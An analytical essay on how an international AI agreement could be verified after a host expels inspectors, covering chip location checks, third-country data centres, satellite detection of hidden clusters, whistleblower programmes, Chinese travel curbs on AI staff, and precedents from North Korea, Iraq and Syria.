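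No public evidence shows that the H20 had these functions, but US lawmakers had already proposed similar ones. Earlier in 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, included the tracking. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left throttling and further data collection to a later study.

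Nvidia then developed its own location-checking software, which it described to Tom's Hardware as a "customer-installed software agent" for monitoring the health and inventory of a fleet of chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, under 3 percent of the number Nvidia shipped in 2023. Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the company gave no start date for the new requirement.

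The software judges a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message and gets the chip's signed answer 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most

(300 × 5) / 2 = 750 km

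away. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, because that round trip takes at least 30 milliseconds. An owner can slow the answer down and make a chip look farther away than it is, but can't make it look closer without the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart consider the protection of that key the main security problem.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks on chips are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is good enough to catch a chip smuggled into another country, but much less useful for an AI agreement, in which a host could move chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one across the same city. Location checks also don't show what a chip is computing.

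In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but Fleet Intelligence makes his account plausible.

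A separate objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that built-in location checks would create new vulnerabilities in systems that the United States and its allies use. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, and that adding location would require little technical change. This reply is fairly convincing for location, since an attacker who broke into the reporting software would mostly learn where chips are. It would not apply to a shut-off function, which could let an attacker disable a country's data centres.

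The bill is now close to becoming law. In July 2026 senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, signed off on it on 3 December. Congress had not yet voted on the combined package when Faisal described the deal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

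As drafted, the Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip as proof of location. Only the signals would keep working after a host state shut out inspectors and put pressure on the company. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a version that gives the Commerce Department a year to study tamper prevention and ways of verifying a chip's workload, and would allow the department to require these measures within a further two years. Even if the bill passes this month, American law might therefore not require workload checks before the end of 2029, and the checks would cover only chips subject to American rules. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the fewer American chips China buys, the less an agreement can rely on features that American companies build into them.

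### Putting the computers in a third country

An owner could also place its largest clusters on the territory of a neutral state. For example, China and the United States could each agree to do their biggest training runs in data centres in a third country, which would admit inspectors under its own treaty. Neither could expel the inspectors by refusing visas or closing a site. If one of them left the agreement, the logs, sensors and trusted cluster would still be there, along with people who could use them.

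Distance would not be much of an obstacle. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, takes up about 60 terabytes, which an ordinary 10-gigabit line can carry in just over 13 hours. For users 5,000 kilometres away, the cable would add about a twentieth of a second to each answer. Faisal reports that Chinese AI firms already use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, and that the AI Overwatch Act is partly aimed at them. Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide. Washington is therefore restricting the kind of arrangement an inspectorate might want to encourage.

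The main drawback for the owner would be less control. The third country could seize the machines, cut their power or copy the models, or let an ally do so. Its courts could freeze the site in an unrelated commercial dispute. In a war, the owner might lose its best computers on the first day, or an enemy might bomb them with little risk of retaliation against its own territory. No major power is likely to put military work there, and many would hesitate to send their citizens' personal data. Splitting the clusters between two or three neutral states would reduce the danger from any one of them, but it would require more buildings and staff and make connections between sites slower.

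The owner could also take its results home before it broke the agreement. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in 27 minutes. Inspectors could slow this down by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits per second, the site could still send out about 300,000 tokens of text every second, but copying the model would take more than 18 days. The limit would also have to cover disks that people carry out of the building.

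Hosting computers abroad covers only those the owner chooses to send. A state could place 50,000 chips under perfect supervision in a neutral country and keep another 50,000 in a tunnel at home, where the neutral country's inspectors have no right to go.

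## Watching from outside the country

Other governments must rely on what they can observe from abroad to find a cluster hidden in a tunnel, or to track a known one after inspectors are expelled. Satellites can photograph a site without the host government's consent. Foreign chipmakers know roughly what they have sold, and every data centre must release heat.

### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, publishes estimates for 96 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Building permits and company statements provide some of the remaining details.

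Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. The analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and estimate their capacity with a model fitted to hundreds of commercial products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit for the building implies.

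Suppose the same seven towers appeared in pictures of an undeclared site in China. Some of the cooling serves power supplies and lighting, so an analyst might divide by 1.1 to get the power of the computing equipment:

210.5 / 1.1 ≈ 191 MW

Epoch AI often multiplies a chip's own power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server and the network. If each chip draws one kilowatt, the site holds about

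191,000 / (1 × 1.74) ≈ 110,000 chips

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time, so the likely range is 78,000 to 154,000 chips.

Not knowing the type of chip adds more uncertainty. Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's computing power. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, provides about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 480 at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The imaginary site could therefore have from 65,000 to 314,000 H100-equivalents.

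Even the lowest figure is 13 times the 5,000 chips that could complete a run of 10^25 operations in two months, so the wide range hardly matters for judging whether the site could break a limit on training. But if the host had declared 100,000 chips and moved 5,000 of them to a hidden site, nobody could detect the removal by observing the cooling towers.

Analysts make larger errors when they misidentify equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the power capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips. Analysts can catch such errors by comparing several sources. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and settled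 on 147.

Analysts can also use satellite images to check an owner's claims. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the announcement with a satellite image taken 18 days earlier, in which even the foundations were unfinished. The steel did not near completion until August.

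Other instruments help show whether a finished site is running. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published one of a Texas data centre showing heat from individual cooling systems and substations. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the exhaust from the gas turbines at Colossus 2. Turbines without catalytic cleaning emitted about 0.93 ± 0.18 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, so a plume of 200 kilograms an hour would imply about 215 MW. This method works only where a site burns its own gas, and a host could defeat it by cleaning the exhaust.

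### Chips sold and chips located

Another way to look for hidden computing is to count the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those that analysts can place. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it had found the buildings housing only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

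Since then Epoch AI has located many more data centres. It estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the remaining capacity is probably in ordinary smaller data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes that these agencies already know where the large AI data centres are.

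Public coverage of China is much thinner. Only three of the 86 sites then on Epoch AI's list were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks one of the best-documented Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia, building by building. It judges whether a building has started operating partly by the coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. Its estimate for the site rose from 42 MW in June 2025 to 170 MW, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents, in August 2026.

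That is about 3 percent of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents estimated in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. The estimate adds up chip shipments, domestic production and reports of smuggling, and also includes Western cloud computing used by Chinese companies. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The second analyst knew the first figure and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

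A 10 percent error in China's total would be 270,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 54 clusters of 5,000. The unit can also mislead. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips as about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at answering users' questions.

Counting China's AI chips from outside the country will get harder as China buys fewer foreign ones. Nvidia publishes its revenue, and American officials can demand its sales records. Analysts have to estimate Huawei's output from the capacity of Chinese factories and the share of chips that come out usable. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, but foreign governments can't audit those figures without China's permission.

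### Small sites and hidden ones

Satellites become much less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten work through three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from above | Data centres at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 |
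| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning, on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A program by the researcher Joshua Clymer looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew only 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be somewhat under 10 MW. But a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which could complete the earlier example of a large training run, draws only about 5 MW. This kind of search might therefore not find it reliably, even if nobody had tried to hide it.

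Deliberate concealment makes larger sites possible too. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would give off up to 200 MW of heat, and the water above it would warm by roughly

heat / (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

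A cluster 100 metres wide would warm the water by 0.3°C if the current ran at 0.17 metres a second and the heat mixed through 10 metres of water. The sea surface naturally varies by about that much, and most coastal currents are faster, so a thermal satellite would probably detect nothing. Microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but someone would usually have to place them inside the host's territorial waters.

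Construction of an offshore data center would be much easier to notice than the finished site. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. Ships would also have to return for repairs. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many faults in such clusters need a person to unplug or clean something. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state hiding chips would do better to put them in a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

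Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar limit for sites on land, where they cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state is actively hiding them. Since construction is the most visible stage, the inspectorate should start collecting images before an agreement takes effect. Otherwise, a cheating state that finished digging the year before would have only the entrance left to hide.

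### What is the data centre computing?

Pictures of a data centre's roof don't show what the chips inside are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can even distinguish AI data centres from others. Thermal images may show that a site is in use, because its temperature stays nearly constant through the day, but not what it is used for. The Texas site in SatVu's image, for example, belongs to a bitcoin-mining company and needed power and cooling for the same reason an AI cluster does.

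Better power measurements would help only a little. Epoch AI says data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. If a 170 MW site went from 60 to 80 percent, it would draw another 34 MW, several times what the 5,000-chip training run needs. The owner could say that more people were using its chatbot, and an outside observer could not disprove this.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect from abroad. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and it has never signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, which has not entered into force. The country carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017, and the international network that monitors for nuclear tests detected every one. The first had a yield of less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife, in northern Canada, picked up traces of radioactive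 xenon from the explosion.

Even this network has gaps. It found no radioactive gas after North Korea's 2009 test, and seismic data could not show whether the 2017 device was a true hydrogen bomb, as North Korea claimed. But other governments knew within hours that something had exploded and where.

The training run in the example would use about 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly the energy of a six-kiloton nuclear explosion. The explosion releases that energy in a fraction of a second, shakes the ground in a way that seismologists can usually tell from an earthquake, and leaves gases that few other activities produce, whereas the data centre releases it as warm air over two months. The same chips would give off much the same heat if they were used to write emails or model proteins.

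In 2018, China declined to renew the visa of Megha Rajagopalan, a BuzzFeed News reporter. She then investigated detention camps in Xinjiang from abroad with the architect Alison Killing and the programmer Christo Buschek. They noticed that the Chinese map service Baidu showed blank squares over known camps, so they searched for other blank squares and checked them against foreign satellite images. By 2020, they had identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017.

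Baidu's censorship had helped show the team where to look, and they could recognise a camp by its high walls, guard towers and fenced yards. A data centre also has fences, but its design is the same whether or not the model inside is legal. The pictures of the camps also could not show who was held there or how guards treated them, so the team interviewed more than two dozen former detainees, most of whom had reached Kazakhstan.

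### Closing the records

A host state that wants to stop this kind of research can close its records. In 2022 Chinese data companies began cutting off foreign users. Company registers such as Qichacha and Tianyancha became hard to access from abroad, and the financial data firm Wind stopped giving some foreign clients company ownership data. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing acted partly because American think tanks had used such sources to study its military technology.

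Court records became scarcer for Chinese readers as well. Courts had been publishing far fewer judgments online for several years, and in late 2023 the country's top court told them to put their rulings in a new internal database. A foreign analyst might once have learned from a lawsuit over an unpaid bill whether a construction firm really built a warehouse.

A large building remains visible when a state closes its records, but it becomes harder to interpret. At Horinger, Epoch AI used a local government notice to judge when one building was complete. It also used a report that about 76 percent of the area's server racks were occupied. If the authorities had withheld that figure and Epoch AI had assumed full racks, its estimates for the buildings would have been about a third higher.

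An AI agreement should list the records each party must keep open to the inspectorate, including company registers, building and environmental permits, and applications for large grid connections. The inspectorate should copy them every month. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation, so copies made just before a party cut off access would still help inspectors find sites that opened a year or two later.

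### Treaties that protect satellites

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or impede them by deliberate concealment. Such clauses matter after an expulsion because a host can comply with them without letting anyone into the country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten bans on interference and seven on concealment in their Uppsala data, all in bilateral treaties. They say a similar clause in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

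At least two precedents fall outside that count. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, banned both interference and concealment. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, also forbids interference. Negotiators would have to adapt an existing clause rather than invent one. The 1972 ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. With the same exception, an AI company could keep using buildings like Amazon's, which hide their cooling from above for ordinary reasons.

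An AI agreement should require large data centres to leave their cooling equipment and substations visible to satellites. It could also borrow from START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, under which each side could ask the other to display mobile missile launchers in the open for its satellites. The inspectorate could ask a host state to switch off a named hall for six hours while a thermal satellite passed over. If a hall that the host had declared idle cooled noticeably, it had been running and the declaration was false. The owner would lose a few hours of computing, so the agreement would have to limit the number of requests.

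### How much to rely on them

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements to their six layers of verification. Unlike a full layer, images could not verify compliance on their own. They are most useful in the search for hidden clusters, but they work badly when a cluster is small or underground.

There is still a good case for giving satellite images a larger role in an agreement that may lose its inspectors. They are available now, unlike the chip and network devices. Anyone can buy a commercial image and check the claim made about it, whereas an intelligence agency usually asks other governments to trust its sources. A large cluster is also harder to move than uranium, because 100,000 chips need another building with at least 100 MW of power and cooling, which analysts can look for.

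Better satellites would not make every kind of rule verifiable. A host that had expelled inspectors from its declared sites would cheat there, because that is where the checks would be weakest.

Negotiators who expect to lose access could instead set limits on things that are visible from abroad. For example, they could ban any AI data centre above 50 MW except at agreed sites, and cap the power of those sites. A prohibited building or set of cooling towers would then be a violation in itself, and the host could not explain it away as heavy chatbot use. This rule is cruder, because it would also stop a company from building a 200 MW centre for harmless work. A state whose engineers could train a model across distant sites might also evade it by splitting a forbidden run among several permitted sites.

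## Getting information from people inside AI projects

Many of the people who work at a data centre know what it is computing, which a satellite can't show. They write the training code, keep the chips running and approve the spending. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on such people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A whistleblower deliberately reveals a violation, while an interviewee may reveal one by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Neither method needs new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could have both working within a year.

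The likely witnesses depend on the violation. AI researchers are best placed to notice that a company has misdescribed a model, and the staff who run a cluster may see undeclared jobs. A hidden cluster also involves builders, guards, chip suppliers, and finance and procurement staff, so it probably has the most potential witnesses. This is useful because satellites can easily miss a small hidden cluster.

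### Which parts need the host's cooperation

| Method | Does it need the host? | After an expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Regular private visits by staff to the inspectorate | Yes | Stops |
| Interviews in a neutral country | Yes, for anyone who needs permission to travel | Reaches only people already abroad |
| Anonymous reports over the internet | No, but the host can block or watch the channel | Continues, at the sender's risk |
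| Asylum | Not for the offer, but the host can stop people leaving | Helps only those who get out |
| Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | No | Continues |

National intelligence is the source least affected when a state expels investigators. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from its members' intelligence agencies. They note that an inspectorate with its own spies would create a new espionage risk for every party. Governments without strong agencies could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating. Both have a motive to do so, but they also have a motive to exaggerate.

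### How private visits would work

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way across the internet. It doesn't help an engineer whose computer is compromised, or who works under a camera. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send staff to a building near their offices that the inspectorate secures. All the relevant employees would go, and everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not mark anyone out as an informant. A visit could go as follows:

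1. The company loads its declarations about the employee's work onto an ordinary computer. They might include training code and a list of which projects used which chips.
2. The employee reads them in a room with one representative from each side, neither of whom can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The inspectorate takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, to check that the company has made the same declarations elsewhere.
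4. In private, the employee tells the inspectorate whether the declarations match what they know.

The two sides agree on the questions beforehand. An employee may describe a violation in outline and say where to look, but may not hand over model weights, data or code. The company can also ask its staff what the inspectors asked, in case they were seeking trade secrets. This is a reasonable protection, but it gives the host an excuse to question every employee after every visit. The agreement could limit these debriefings to the inspectors' questions and exclude the employees' answers, though nobody could enforce that.

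Interviewing each of 300 employees for half an hour a month would take 150 hours, about one interviewer's working month. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Interviewing everyone at either company would take 50,000 hours a month, so the inspectorate would have to choose the most relevant employees. A company might leave someone off its employee list or send an impostor. Inspectors could compare the names with published papers and test whether people know what their jobs require. Using impostors would also increase the number of people who could report the deception.

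Formal interviews could use the same narrow questions. Scher and Thiergart want them held in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty of November 2025, is weaker here because it would let a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher is unlikely to accuse the government with an official in the room.

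UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had much stronger rights. In November 2002 the Security Council authorised them to interview anyone without Iraqi officials present, and to take interviewees and their families abroad. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews. Ten had agreed to the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, said undue influence was hard to exclude inside Iraq and that he would soon request interviews abroad. The war began less than two weeks later, before any interviews abroad took place. Some of those who refused private interviews may have had something to hide, but others may have wanted an official there to confirm that they had revealed nothing.

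### How many people have to know

Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and that each has an independent probability *q* of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each person's independent chance of reporting, *q*, is 1 percent, the chance of at least one report is 95 percent with 300 people and 18 percent with 20. If *q* is 0.1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent even with 300 people. The success of a whistleblower programme therefore depends on how many people the host has to trust, but the formula can't predict how well one would work because nobody has measured *q* for a secret AI project.

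Developers' papers and announcements give some idea of *n*. The table applies the formula to counts collected by Baker and colleagues and to those in the draft treaty.

| Model | Listed contributors | Chance of a report if *q* = 1% | If *q* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, core contributors only | 85 | 57% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 168 | 82% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | 86% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 470 | 99% | 38% |
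| Gemini, first version | 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

The two Chinese models in the table have fewer listed contributors than GPT-5 or Gemini, as does a third Chinese model, Qwen3, with 177. If the lists are comparable, whistleblowing would work less well in China even if Chinese engineers were just as willing to talk. But developers decide whom to list, and they usually leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. A government planning to cheat would also use as few people as it could. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing needed to develop a frontier model.

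The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness, because surveillance affects everyone on a project at once. Suppose there is an even chance that the security service watches the staff so closely that nobody dares to report. Otherwise, each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 300 people reports is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.98^300) ≈ 50 percent

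instead of 95 percent, and adding more people can't raise it above 50. One well-publicised arrest can have the same effect by frightening all the others. People also influence each other in the opposite direction, since one person's resignation may encourage colleagues to speak, but the host has far more control over fear than the inspectorate has over courage.

The formula also applies to false reports. At an honest company with 1,000 employees, if each has a 0.1 percent chance of making a false accusation in a given year, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. A single report should therefore lead to a check before any penalty.

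When AI does the research, there are fewer human witnesses. Baker and colleagues warned of this in July 2025, and AI has since taken over much of the programming at leading labs. If a project that once needed 300 people needs only 20, and each person's chance of reporting (*q*) stays at 1 percent, the chance of a report falls from 95 to 18 percent. It would probably fall further, because the host could choose its 20 most loyal people. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require AI systems working as engineers, like human engineers, to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A host that wanted to cheat would first need someone to remove that behaviour, and that person could become a whistleblower. But the host would still control whether the AI could send a message out.

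People would still have to build and repair the data centres, and some kinds of cheating need rare skills. Faking reports from a chip's security features would probably take hardware security specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, and another put the number in Europe at 200 or more. An inspectorate could meet most of them, but it would have much more trouble meeting the specialists inside intelligence agencies, whom a cheating state would be more likely to use.

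### How China keeps its AI staff at home

In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the US government would detain them as bargaining chips. According to reports that March, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, was holding some employees' passports.

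The restrictions then spread, and in May 2026 Chinese agencies were requiring important AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were asking senior researchers to hand over their passports.

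By late September the limits also applied to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*. The limits were not a complete ban, and it was unclear how many families they covered. Beijing planned to add more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relayed the same report.

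A regulation that took effect on 15 September lets ministries impose an exit ban on a citizen who breaks export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated in Sinocism, 2026). This ban has no stated time limit, although bans on other grounds in the same article last from six months to three years. Officials normally have to give written reasons, but they need not tell the person about the ban at all if doing so could affect national security, so an engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

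Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, note that the new rule requires a violation, so a person's job or employer alone does not trigger it. Their reading fits the text, but it gives whistleblowers little protection, because an engineer who described a training method to foreigners might well break the technology-trade rules unless China exempted reports to an inspectorate. The approval system that Bloomberg described also restricts people who have not been accused of anything.

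China has ordinary reasons to worry about losing people and technology. Bloomberg linked the tighter rules partly to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, which Beijing later made Meta undo. During the review, China barred the start-up's co-founders from travelling, according to Particle.news' *China Broadens Travel Controls for Top AI Staff at Private Firms*. The United States doesn't appear to stop its own AI engineers from going abroad, but it restricts what they can say. US export rules can require a licence before someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even in conversation, as the draft treaty notes. Any law that protects employees who answer inspectors would have to override these trade rules in both countries.

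The travel limits largely defeat the purpose of interviews on neutral ground. If an engineer needs permission to travel, the inspected state decides whom the inspectors meet. An engineer whose spouse and children have to stay behind also can't speak safely, even in a private room in Geneva.

### What exiles could establish about North Korea

People who have left the country can still testify. In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council set up an inquiry into abuses in North Korea, led by Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge. North Korea refused to let the investigators in, and China didn't let them visit its side of the border. The investigators held public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, where more than 80 witnesses and experts spoke, and confidentially interviewed more than 240 other people. In February 2014 they concluded that North Korea was committing crimes against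 humanity. They estimated that it held 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners in four large camps.

The inquiry accepted that an event had happened if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe it, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Investigators judged whether each witness was reliable and compared accounts from people who had been in the same places. They also used satellite images of the camps, in which former guards and prisoners could identify buildings. They invited North Korea to take part in the hearings, but it did not.

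This comparison mattered a year later, when Shin Dong-hyuk, the most famous of the witnesses, admitted in January 2015 that parts of his life story were wrong, including where some events had happened. North Korea said this discredited the whole inquiry. Kirby replied that Shin was only one witness among many, and that the main findings stood because they didn't depend on him.

An AI inquiry could copy these methods, but it would have less evidence. About 26,000 North Koreans had reached the South by the time Kirby reported, whereas a secret AI project might produce one or two exiles, or none. The camps had existed for decades, so a former prisoner's memories were still useful years later, but a forbidden training run can finish in two months. Chemical weapons inspectors in Syria could compare testimony with physical samples, which AI investigators would rarely have. Exiles would be more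 useful for finding a hidden data centre, which stays in one place for years. Investigators should ask each witness separately for details they can check, such as the building's location, when its cooling started and who supplied its chips.

### Protecting sources and their families

Most potential witnesses outside North Korea were afraid to testify to Kirby's inquiry, even in confidence, because of what might happen to relatives at home. In October 2014 North Korea released a video in which Shin's father denied his son's account.

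The draft treaty makes it a violation to retaliate against whistleblowers or their families, including by imprisoning them or limiting their movement. It also voids confidentiality contracts that would prevent a report, and has states offer asylum and safe-conduct papers. But a host that has already expelled the inspectors is unlikely to respect a ban on retaliation. Safe-conduct papers from another government won't get an engineer past a Chinese border officer, and the 1951 Refugee Convention covers only people outside their own country.

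A 1949 US law lets in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The scientists could leave largely because the Soviet Union, which would have stopped them, no longer existed.

A source may not be safe even abroad. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, gave his photographs of it to The Sunday Times in London. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and kidnapped him, and an Israeli court later sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

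Money may help persuade people to report, but it can also endanger them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, and paid them about $600 million in 2023. Baker and colleagues suggest similar rewards for AI, paid only when other evidence confirms the report, to discourage false claims. The draft treaty leaves rewards out because governments may see them as paying citizens to betray their country. A prosecutor could also use the payment as evidence of espionage. The inspectorate should therefore hold any reward abroad until the person and their close family have left the country.

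Another part of the draft could expose sources directly. It requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the compliance information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese violation, Beijing would be entitled to the report. Removing the engineer's name might not help, because if only eight people knew about the hidden cluster, the security service could investigate all of them. The draft also requires a consensus of its Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, for any challenge inspection, so the accused state could block the visit and would know that someone had talked.

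A safer agreement would keep raw reports inside a small unit of the inspectorate and give governments only the unit's conclusions. It would also let inspectors choose most short-notice visits at random. If they made 20 visits a year and a tip had prompted only one, the host could not easily tell which. Random visits stop working as protection once inspectors can't enter, because any detailed accusation after that helps the host identify a source.

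Designers should expect almost no reports from inside the country after an expulsion. The inspectorate can keep an anonymous channel open, but it should not ask anyone still there to use it, since Chinese consultancy employees who had done only commercial research spent months or years in custody. The inspectorate should collect what it can while staff may still speak lawfully, including by interviewing each important employee who changes jobs. After an expulsion, it should look for people who have left the country with their families.

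Inspectors can also learn from researchers' silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The draft treaty would have inspectors keep track of where leading AI researchers work. If 50 of them left their jobs and stopped publishing within a few months of an expulsion, that would be a reason to look for a secret project. Inspectors could notice this without anyone taking the risk of speaking to them, though AI companies also keep their researchers quiet for commercial reasons.

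## What past refusals turned out to hide in Syria and Iraq

When a host refuses access, other governments have to guess what it is hiding, and they seldom learn whether they guessed right. They did learn in the cases of Syria and Iraq, which both obstructed inspectors for years. After each government fell, investigators could search the country and question people who had run its weapons programmes. Western governments had accused both countries of keeping chemical weapons, and they were right about Syria but wrong about Iraq.

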